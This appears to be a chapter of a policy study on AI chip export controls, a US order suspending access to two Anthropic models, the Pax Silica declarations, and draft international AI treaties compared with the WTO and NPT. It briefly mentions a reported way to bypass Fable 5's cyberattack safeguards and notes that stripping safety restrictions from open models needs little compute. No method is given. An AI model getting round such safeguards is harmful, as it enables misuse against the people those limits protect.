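A country may have little control over the chips on its territory. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. All five are American, but they also build data centres abroad. If a chip in Malaysia belongs to Microsoft, the Malaysian government has to rent it like any other customer. The dataset credits compute to its owner, not its user, so the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic rent are counted under the companies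 that own them. It also leaves out chips smuggled into China.

Most countries have no large AI data centres. In 2025, researchers at the University of Oxford mapped those of the big cloud companies and found them in just over 30 countries.

A country that already has chips is under pressure too, because if its supplier cuts it off, within a year it will be far behind countries that can still buy. New computing capacity doubles every nine months, or grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, the chips sold over the next twelve months will have about one and a half times the computing power of all the chips sold before them.

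### The companies every advanced chip depends on

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, will sell 5.9 million of them this year, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022, and analysts use it as a unit for comparing compute. Google, Amazon and AMD, which are also American, design AI chips as well.

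TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly enough. Most of this memory comes from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung. TSMC prints the finest circuits with machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes those machines.

Any of these countries could interrupt the supply, so the United States needs the others to cooperate, or some way to make their companies follow American rules. In ASML's case it sought cooperation by pressing the Dutch government, which has never let the company sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. As a result, SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, fits about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC does.

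### From a licence in Washington to a data centre in Thailand

In October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, to export the most powerful AI chips to China. BIS has since extended the requirement beyond exporters in the United States to companies that have never traded from there.

American export law reaches chips made in Taiwan through the *foreign direct product rule*. The rule covers a product made abroad if certain American technology or software went into making it, or if the factory's equipment depends on such technology. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so the rule covers nearly every advanced AI chip. In 2023 BIS required a licence to send such chips anywhere to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under an American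 arms embargo, so a Chinese firm could no longer avoid this requirement by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explained that officials would normally refuse these licences but approve sales to other buyers in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam.

BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended US export controls over foreign-made chip-making equipment. It exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that had similar controls of their own. A government could thus spare its companies from the American rule by adopting similar controls.

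Chinese companies could still rent computing time on AI chips abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, partly because data centres there served Chinese customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) described. A new rule on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to stop this.

The rule requires a licence when a data centre anywhere in the world gives companies whose parent is in China or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million points of "total processing performance". BIS calculates the points by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 15,824 points, so the limit is about 758 H100s.

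Suppose a Thai company bought 2,000 H100s in 2024 and rents 500 of them to a games developer in Singapore that has a Chinese parent. Those 500 chips total 7.9 million points, which is below the limit, so the Thai company needs no licence. In 2027 the customer asks for 800 chips, or 12.7 million points. The chips stay in Bangkok, but BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, so the Thai company needs American permission. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) pointed out that the rule can cover chips installed years ago. A data centre already serving such customers above the limit has 90 days from the start of the rule to get a licence.

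The Thai company might not ask. But it will want newer chips, and before shipping them the supplier must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Few suppliers would risk that, so the American government gets private companies to do most of its checking abroad.

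The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires a licence to send the most advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. A Thai cloud company therefore needs US permission to install these chips in its own country, while an American competitor there may not.

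The rule also puts pressure on governments. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them or put their companies on the Entity List, which names foreign firms that exporters generally can't supply without a licence. Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

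None of the five countries agreed to this. The Vienna Convention's protection for non-parties does not help them, because the rule is American law, not a treaty. Like anyone else, their governments may send comments until 19 January 2027, but the rule already applies.

The legal basis for controlling remote access to chips is open to doubt even in the United States. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, and it asked Congress for a new law on remote access, which has not passed. But it now says its 2023 rule always covered some rentals, for example when a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's compute. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's advice that companies in violation "should submit a voluntary self disclosure". The doubt does little to help the Thai company, because a supplier worried about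 its own legal position will demand the customer records anyway.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for all customers instead of trying to sort them by nationality.

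The government was apparently concerned about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use in cyberattacks, a problem Anthropic called narrow. The case was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The government relaxed the controls on 30 June. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). The government also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers, according to Nolan.

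Cutting off access to a model takes effect much faster than cutting off the supply of chips. A hospital that owns chips can keep using them for years after its supplier stops selling, but one that relies on a model running in someone else's data centre can lose access the same day.

The suspension did not bind foreign states to any rule. A supplier can change a state's behavior only if the state knows what it must do to get the supply back. In June, Washington negotiated with an American company, and foreign governments had nothing to comply with. The Commerce Department can withdraw access again, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. In it, Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked that trusted partners help set such controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

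The European Commission said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reported that European researchers disagreed about what to do. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run capable models of its own. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute did not believe Europe could compete with the newest American models. He proposed securing access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible threats in trade policy. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen pointed out that Europe lacks the large data centres and the electricity that a European model would need.

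### Pax Silica

The United States has also tried to organise the countries on which the chip supply depends. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica with the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Their declaration on supply chains had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF (2026), a Washington technology policy think tank. The European Commission signed for the EU in June (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), when Europeans still could not use Fable 5.

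On 15 November ten participants signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprinted the text. The signatories declare that protecting two things is essential to their economic security. One is "sensitive technologies", such as the goods, software, materials and knowledge that AI supply chains need and that "hostile actors" could use to gain a military advantage or economic leverage. The other is the infrastructure behind those supply chains, including ports, communications networks and energy systems. They also want diversified suppliers and joint efforts against economic coercion. Five working groups are to turn this into practice:

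- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in key sectors
- cooperation across the AI supply chain
- "safe harbors" and supply chain security hubs
- the security and resilience of AI

The declaration creates no legal obligation and identifies no hostile actor. The working groups may matter more, since they could decide which technologies need protection and who may have them. An Emirati newspaper column, Al Bayan's *باكس سيليكا.. التحالف الذي يعيد رسم خريطة القوة* (2026), argued that helping to make a technology is becoming a way to help write its rules. At least 15 signatories of the 2025 declaration were not among the ten. Taiwan and the Netherlands were not among them either, though nobody can currently make the most advanced chips without them.

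Signing the declaration did not exempt any country from American controls. BIS released its remote access rule within a day of the declaration. The rule requires licences for chips going to Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, except for preapproved buyers in the Emirates. Chip designers based in Israel cannot get "authorized" status under the rule, so Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for any that BIS has not already approved.

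China objected to the group. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive groups (VOA, 2026). When Pax Silica launched in 2025, the State Department said it was not meant to isolate any country. But the new text includes a complaint about "non-market policies and practices", a phrase American officials mostly use about China, so Beijing has some reason to think the group is aimed at it.

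### What sixteen chips can do

A limit on chips prevents large AI training runs far better than small ones. Developers measure a training run by the total number of operations it takes, and draft treaties on AI would set limits in the same terms. A government or company with 16 H100 chips can perform 16 × 989 trillion, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶, operations per second. At that rate, a training run of 10²² operations would take about 632,000 seconds, or just over a week. A run of 10²⁴ operations, a hundred times larger, would take about two years.

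The table also includes 750 chips, roughly the limit in the November rule, and 100,000 chips, which the largest developers can afford.

| Training run | 16 H100s | 750 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² operations | 7 days | 4 hours | 2 minutes |
| 10²⁴ operations | 2 years | 16 days | 3 hours |
| 10²⁶ operations | 200 years | 4 years | 12 days |

All these times assume the chips run at full speed. In practice they spend much of a training run waiting for data, so real times might be twice as long or more.

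OpenAI trained GPT-3, its leading model of 2020, with about 3 × 10²³ operations, which would take the 16 chips a little over seven months. Developers now use well over 10²⁶ operations to train a frontier model. Nobody could train such a model on 16 chips, and a Chinese company renting just under the limit in the November rule would need years.

Sixteen chips are enough to run a model someone else trained. Together they have 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, which can hold many of the largest openly released models. J's health ministry could use them to serve its hospitals, though not the whole population. It could also adapt a model to its own medical records with far fewer than 10²² operations. Removing the safety restrictions from an open model takes just as little computation, so a limit of this size would not stop that either.

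### Ways around the controls

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is the obvious alternative to Nvidia. It will make about 1.5 million chips this year, but they are much weaker than Nvidia's, and their combined computing power will equal that of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI estimates that this is less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Huawei's main problem is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. If it had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

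China therefore can't replace American chips for anybody who wants to train frontier models, but it could probably supply J's hospitals. Huawei would need less than half a percent of this year's output to give every member of the United Nations the equivalent of 16 H100s. Such chips would presumably come with Chinese conditions, and perhaps American ones too. In 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules, because the company had probably made them with American technology.

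Epoch AI estimated that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s' worth of chips into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's compute. Trade records also point to smuggling, because in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. But smuggling has not closed the compute gap between China and the United States. Large data centres full of smuggled chips are also hard to hide, and their operators can't easily get repairs from the manufacturer.

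Openly released models get around the controls without any chips crossing a border, and neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off a copy that J has downloaded. J is less certain to get the next version. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned that nobody should count on companies to keep releasing such models.

Better methods also weaken any fixed limit. If developers could train the same model with a tenth of the operations, the 16 chips would finish the two-year run in about ten weeks. Operation counts are also becoming a poorer measure of the capacity to run models. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. A rule based on raw power therefore misses much of the improvement.

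Chip controls are strongest against the few states and companies that want very large amounts of compute. Malaysia, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, which plan to build big data centres, have more to lose than Djibouti. At the WTO, by contrast, the smallest members usually found it hardest to resist pressure. Because chip controls mainly affect large buyers, they could help enforce a rule on frontier training but would probably be a poor way to enforce one on everyday uses of AI.

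### What the controls cost

China can retaliate because it dominates the supply of materials that chip-making and many other industries need. In 2024 it refined 91% of the rare earths used in magnets and made 94% of one important type of permanent magnet, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by Al Bayan. In September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their subsidiaries. Ten days later China announced worldwide export controls on rare earths that covered some foreign-made goods containing Chinese material, much as American rules cover foreign-made chips. In November both governments suspended their measures for a year (Squire Patton Boggs, 2025). China used its dominance in rare earths to win relief from American controls, which a country that only buys chips could not have done. Its own use of worldwide controls also makes its complaint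 about exclusive groups less convincing.

The controls cost American companies sales and can help their competitors. After exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China paused, Huawei became the country's main source of AI compute, according to Epoch AI. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let China buy the more powerful H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's conditions include tests by an independent laboratory before shipment and a list of remote users in China, Russia and several other countries. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, argues that the controls should remain because Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia. If he is right, Washington loses less by refusing to sell, since Chinese buyers have no equal substitute.

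Allies may also look for other suppliers. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments were joining Pax Silica and working with American technology where they could, but concluding, "We'll build around what we can't." Building alternatives will take years, if it works at all, and until then these governments will need American chips.

### Chips compared with market access

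In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community threatened to withdraw guaranteed access to their markets. Nearly every state has a market, and a large one gives its government something to bargain with even if the country makes no advanced technology. India and Brazil can attach conditions to the sale of AI in their countries, and Macron's proposal on the Paris Call would use the EU's market in the same way. Very few states can withhold an advanced chip or a machine that no one else makes, so most governments cannot respond to such a threat with a similar one.

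States also have less procedural protection against export controls than they had in the TRIPS negotiations. Governments that disliked TRIPS could take part in the GATT talks for several years, and any of them could have formally objected. In return for their consent, they got longer deadlines and a promise to phase out textile quotas. An American export rule needs no foreign government's consent, so a coalition of African or Asian states cannot block it. A WTO complaint is unlikely to help, since the trade rules have a security exception. When China brought a complaint against the American chip controls in December 2022, the United States replied that the WTO was the wrong place to settle questions of national security.

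If a country carries out a threat to close its market, its own consumers visibly pay more for imports. Withholding chips costs the seller revenue, but while demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can usually sell them to another buyer.

So far the United States has mostly used its control of chips to keep compute away from China. A Thai data centre's licence does not depend on whether its customers train safe or dangerous models. No government has yet made access to chips conditional on following an international AI rule, the way the Nuclear Suppliers Group made reactors conditional on inspections. But the remote access rule already has much of what such a condition would need, including a threshold, customer checks and a licence that officials can refuse.

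Europe is the only other Western power that might bargain on equal terms, since it has a large market and ASML. *Pax Silica*, from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, argues that Europe's lack of a common semiconductor policy weakens its position. Europe would also find it hard to carry out a threat to withhold ASML's machines, because TSMC needs them to make the chips that European companies buy.

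## Draft AI treaties written by a few for everyone

Several researchers have drafted agreements that would make a country's chip supply depend on whether it follows an international AI rule. The most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of *artificial superintelligence*, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that could last for decades, set out in 15 articles, each with a commentary.

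*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes a warning that its authors are "not well-versed in international law". They do not expect governments to adopt the treaty soon, and they call many of its numbers guesses. The draft is still useful because it covers matters that summit declarations leave out, such as who may change the rules and what happens to a state that refuses them.

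### Two governments on the Council

Article III creates an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. The Council acts by consensus, so either government can block a decision. It sets the budget, which its members pay, and appoints the head of a technical body that tracks chips and monitors training. In an emergency, the head can change the training limits immediately, but the change expires after 30 days unless both governments approve it.

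Scher and colleagues propose such a small Council because no halt would work without the two countries that do most frontier AI development, and because a body with few members can change the rules quickly. They expect that other powerful states might negotiate seats, though MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the United States and China. The Council may invite parties of its choice to a discussion and show them confidential information. This resembles a Green Room invitation, except that the invited parties cannot object afterwards at a full meeting.

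Under Article XIV, parties outside the Council may recommend amendments, which the Council may ignore. An amendment takes effect as soon as the Council's members agree on it, and the other parties do not have the usual right to decline it. All parties may attend a review conference every three years, but the conference cannot change the text.

Suppose E, one of the outside members in the ten-state example, joins this agreement, and its hospitals want to train a model on medical records with 5 × 10²² operations. On 16 H100 chips, that would take at least five weeks. The run is above the monitoring limit, so E must first give the technical body's staff supervised access to all the code and data, and the developers may use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors from the United States and China must then visit the site and approve the run in writing. The technical body can relax these rules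 for medical uses if neither Council member objects. If the Chinese inspector refuses, E can complain to the Council, but China has a veto there.

The veto also protects the two governments from inspection. Any party may request a short-notice inspection in another country, but the Council has to approve it by consensus, and no clause excludes the accused government from the decision. Scher and colleagues took the idea of short-notice inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it. The draft gives the two governments a power like the one accused governments had to block trade dispute panels, which the WTO removed in 1995.

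The United States and China would use their own intelligence services to monitor each other, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with them. Other parties would have no equivalent right, so they would largely have to trust that the two countries were complying.

### Where the training limits come from

Developers would need approval for any training run above 10²² operations, and runs above 10²⁴ would be banned. The limit for further training of an existing model would be 10²³. Each party would have 120 days to put every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s under monitoring, either by opening the data centre that houses it to inspectors or by moving the chips to a data centre that is open to them.

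Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they count training operations instead. They chose 10²⁴ because they thought models of that size were not yet dangerous and wanted a margin in case training methods improved. That is about a third of the 3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model. A hobbyist is unlikely to exceed 10²² by accident, and models of that size had so far seemed harmless.

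The ceiling on further training covers models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations and had released many of them for anyone to download. Governments cannot recall the released models, but they can try to stop people from making them much more capable.

Better methods would soon undermine the limits. According to an estimate cited in the paper, the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by two thirds every year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²² operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ today, without needing an inspector's approval. Article VIII therefore restricts research into more efficient training and better chips. This is probably the most intrusive part of the draft, since a university in any member country could break the rule by publishing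 a paper. Without this article, the technical body would have to keep lowering the limits until they covered ordinary computers.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that the thresholds at which recent drafts start regulating range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. At the lowest threshold, a state with a few dozen chips would have to report what it trains, while the highest would affect only large developers. Whoever sets the threshold therefore largely decides which countries the agreement affects.

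### Refusing to join, and leaving

Article I allows only parties to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Under Article VI, parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the machines that make them to non-parties. They would also need the technical body's permission to sell other advanced chips, including those in smartphones. J, the non-party with the hospital model, could not buy even 16 H100s. It could still rent computing time in a member country under supervision, although the commentary suggests that parties could stop that too.

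Most of these provisions only cut J off, as the coffee and ozone agreements did with non-parties. But if J already owned 2,000 chips, Article I would also forbid J from using them, and the Vienna Convention does not let a treaty impose such a duty on a non-party.

Taiwan's disputed status would make joining difficult, so the commentary proposes that Taiwan declare itself bound and accept inspections, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

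A state may leave the agreement after 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. During that year, Article XV requires it to hand over or destroy its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues want to prevent a state from joining to get chips and then leaving to build a superintelligence with them. They acknowledge finding no earlier treaty with such terms. South Korea would have to give up one of its main industries to leave.

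In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends only four months' notice for withdrawal. In his scenario, China and the members of NATO have signed, and a state outside the agreement starts building a data centre that would bring it level with them. The fastest builders have needed about four months to build one, so a signatory could leave in time to stay ahead. Finke also warns that a state which finds it too hard to leave is more likely to cheat. That seems a fair objection to Article XV, but a short notice period would require every signatory to be ready to resume the race within months.

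### Chips for countries that regulate

Some proposals would restrict access to chips without banning large training runs. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests an international agency that would set common standards for national AI rules and check whether countries meet them. Under a separate "Secure Chips Agreement", members would export the most advanced chips only to countries that passed these checks. This follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members may supply nuclear material to a country without nuclear weapons only if international inspectors can monitor the material.

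The agreement would need active support only from the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which dominate the supply of advanced chips. Belfield expects the agency to start with American allies and without China. He concedes that critics could call the arrangement unfair and arrogant, as they have the NPT, and that chip buyers such as Saudi Arabia might resent it. His main defence is that the United States already denies China advanced chips, so the agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access. A government outside the agreement would have no new legal duty and could still buy nearly all other chips.

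In *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), the United States and its democratic allies would form the core membership, but most states could join if they accepted three commitments: to regulate frontier AI at home, to share its benefits, and to keep high-risk systems away from non-members. Countries that receive the benefits, which might include cash or cheap access to models, would lead the drafting of the benefit-sharing commitment and help shape the whole package "from the beginning". A member that broke the rules could lose access to chips and models.

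Of these proposals, O'Keefe's does the most to bring poorer countries into the drafting, but it is the vaguest about what they would get. O'Keefe admits that nobody yet knows what a fair system for sharing the benefits would look like. He also warns that a country might take the benefits and then leave, so members would be most reluctant to hand over the most useful help, such as chips and complete models.

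An earlier draft, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), is open to all states. It has the same 10²⁴ ceiling as the MIRI draft, but all its parties would meet at least once a year to review the ceiling and would negotiate to create an agency that could adjust it. Parties would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council. Scholefield and colleagues would instead give a network of national AI safety institutes the power to pause dangerous training. Only a few rich countries and the EU had such institutes when they wrote, so unless others set up their own, those few would inspect everybody else's models.

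### Force against a state that never signed

Article XII of the MIRI draft allows any party to take "Protective Actions" against a state, including one that has not joined the treaty, if there is credible evidence that the state is trying to build a superintelligence. Parties should normally first try trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. If they then take Protective Actions, they may sabotage the project by hacking, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. A party that does so must explain its reasons publicly, limit harm to civilians, stop when the threat ends and not annex territory. It does not need permission beforehand, but the Council reviews the action afterwards.

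Under Article II, any unauthorised training above the limits counts as an attempt to build a superintelligence, which makes the evidence easier to find. If J trained a weather model with 2 × 10²⁴ operations, other governments could treat that as proof that it was trying to build one.

Sanctions are easier to justify legally. A state may generally refuse to trade with another or to admit its citizens, unless it has promised otherwise. WTO members have made such promises to one another, so they would have to rely on the WTO's security exception. Freezing J's central bank assets would be harder to defend, because international law usually protects them and J would have broken no obligation that might justify an exception.

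The United Nations Charter forbids states to use military force against one another, with two main exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force, and under Article 51 a state may defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments think this right also covers an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer think it covers a danger that might develop later.

Scher and colleagues base Article XII on Article 51 of the UN Charter, arguing that the scale and speed of the threat may require states to act first. However, their wording allows states to act when the development is imminent, even if an attack is not. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike as a violation of the Charter.

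The paper's argument has some merit. If a superintelligence would kill everyone, no state could wait for the attack and then defend itself. But a government that used force to prevent this would have to rely on a contested forecast. Many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10%, according to the paper, and a state that wanted to bomb a rival's data centre for other reasons could cite the same figure. A rule that allows force on the basis of such forecasts would be difficult to limit to AI.

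A treaty cannot override the UN Charter, because under Article 103 its members' duties under the Charter prevail over their other agreements. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled in Nicaragua v. United States that a state's armaments are limited only by rules it has accepted. By the same reasoning, a state that has accepted no limit on AI training would not break international law by exceeding the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

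The parties would promise not to regard each other's protective actions as aggression. That promise binds only them, so J and its allies could still treat a strike as an illegal attack. The law is less clear if the target is a party such as E, which accepted Article XII when it joined. Members of the African Union gave a similar kind of advance consent in its founding treaty, which lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide. Lawyers disagree about whether such consent is enough without the Security Council's approval, particularly if the government objects at the time.

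The Security Council could lawfully authorise a strike on J, but two governments could not arrange that alone, because they would need nine of the 15 votes and no veto from Russia, France or the United Kingdom.

The commentary lists precedents, including the cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These incidents are good evidence that states will use force to stop a weapons programme, but they don't make that force legal. The commentary also says that similar agreements often leave the threat of force unstated. Omitting Article XII would therefore not protect J from a strike, and J would lose the article's published limits on what the attacker may do.

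### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty got its bargain

The NPT also began with two governments. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired a disarmament committee of 18 nations in Geneva. Eight of its members belonged to neither NATO nor the Warsaw Pact: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic. China, which had tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964, had no seat, and France refused to take its seat.

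On 24 August 1967 the two chairs submitted separate but identical drafts. They left the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it. Under both drafts, countries without nuclear weapons would promise never to acquire them, while those that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 would keep theirs.

The other governments then had about ten months to change the text. They obtained several additions:

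- The August drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. After a Mexican proposal, Article VI committed every party to negotiate on it in good faith.
- Countries with advanced nuclear technology agreed to help others use it for peaceful purposes.
- The treaty would have lasted indefinitely. After Italy and others objected, it was to run for 25 years, and the parties would then decide whether to extend it.
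- An amendment ratified by a majority that included the nuclear states would have bound everybody. In the final text, it binds only the states that ratify it.

States without nuclear weapons wanted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to set a deadline for disarmament, but they did not get one. They also wanted protection against nuclear threats, and received a Security Council resolution instead of a clause in the treaty. The United States offered to open its civilian nuclear sites to inspectors, partly because industrial countries such as West Germany feared that only their companies would face the burden of inspections.

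The General Assembly endorsed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and it entered into force in 1970. India had taken part in the drafting but refused to sign because it considered the obligations unequal. Israel and Pakistan also did not join, and all three countries built nuclear weapons. France and China joined in 1992. Brazil, which had also taken part in the drafting, did not join until 1998.

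The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty now has 191 parties, and nine states have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have them in the 1970s. Alliances and the cost of a bomb also restrained governments, but the treaty probably helped. South Africa dismantled its weapons and joined the treaty in 1991. North Korea, a party since 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Security Council sanctions did not stop its nuclear programme, and governments still disagree about whether the withdrawal was valid.

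The non-nuclear states lost much of their leverage in 1995, when the treaty's 25-year term ended and the parties extended it indefinitely. In return, the nuclear powers promised to conclude a ban on all nuclear tests by 1996. They negotiated one, but it has never entered into force. The United States and Russia have cut their arsenals greatly since the Cold War, yet none of the five recognised nuclear powers has given up its weapons. In 2017, 122 states adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

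### Harsher or milder than the WTO

| Text | Who sets the rules | What other members can do | What a non-party loses | Force against a non-party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO agreements | Small groups draft, all members decide | Object, and decline most amendments | Guaranteed market access | None |
| NPT | Two governments drafted, others added to the text | Decline amendments, or leave after three months | Nuclear supplies without inspections | None in the treaty |
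| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | The United States and China | Recommend changes, or leave without their large chip clusters | Chips and chip-making machines | Allowed, but the Charter still applies |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Probably the United States and its allies | Help develop the standards | The most advanced chips | None |
| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | The United States, its allies and others that join | Negotiate standards and benefits | Chips, and perhaps cloud computing and high-risk models | None |
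| Global compute cap (Miotti) | All parties, at yearly conferences | Take part in the reviews | No trade penalty | None |

Under the MIRI draft, access to chips would attract members, as access to the American and European markets led countries to sign the WTO agreement in 1994. But the draft's terms are harsher. Unlike WTO members, parties outside the Council could not block a new text or decline an amendment, and a country that left would have to give up its chip-making machines.

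But the MIRI draft would require more of its proposed leaders than TRIPS required of the United States. Rich countries gave up little under TRIPS, whereas the MIRI limits would immediately stop American and Chinese companies from training new frontier models, and Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its lead. A small country that had never planned to train such a model would give up much less and would be equally safe if the halt worked. The two governments that wrote the first drafts of the NPT, by contrast, exempted their own weapons.

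The freeze would still favor companies that had trained models before the agreement, most of which are American or Chinese. They could keep running those models, and nobody else could train an equivalent. E's hospitals could download an older open model, but for anything better they would depend on the same foreign firms indefinitely. Unlike the NPT, the draft has no article promising help with peaceful technology, although Miotti's draft has one on sharing the benefits of safe AI.

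Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China could persuade nearly all other states to sign. But the two cannot control the supply of chips without the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which could refuse to cooperate until they had a say in the Council's decisions. The non-nuclear states had similar leverage in 1967, because the NPT would have been pointless if countries able to build a bomb had stayed out. Kenya and Djibouti make no advanced chips and have few to give up, so they would have little to bargain with unless they negotiated as part of a larger group.

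## Legitimacy and ways of choosing who sits in the room

Djibouti has little to withhold in a negotiation on AI, but it can still argue that it ought to be heard. That argument is about *legitimacy*. A rule is legitimate when those subject to it have good reason to accept it as authoritative, even if they would have preferred a different one. Input legitimacy depends on how governments made the rule, and output legitimacy depends on what the rule achieves. Members of a small group tend to defend the group by its results, while governments outside it usually object to how the members were chosen.

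### The club model

In *Between Centralization and Fragmentation*, the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye (2001) called the old way of running the world economy the "club model". After the Bretton Woods conference of 1944, which founded the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, ministers from a fairly small number of mostly rich countries met with others responsible for the same subject. They negotiated in secret and then presented parliaments and the public with a finished deal.

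Opponents at home found these packages hard to take apart. When the US Congress changed parts of the deal that ended the Kennedy Round of trade talks in 1967, other governments wanted the US to change its practice before they would negotiate again. Congress then adopted a "fast-track" procedure that limited its own power to change trade agreements.

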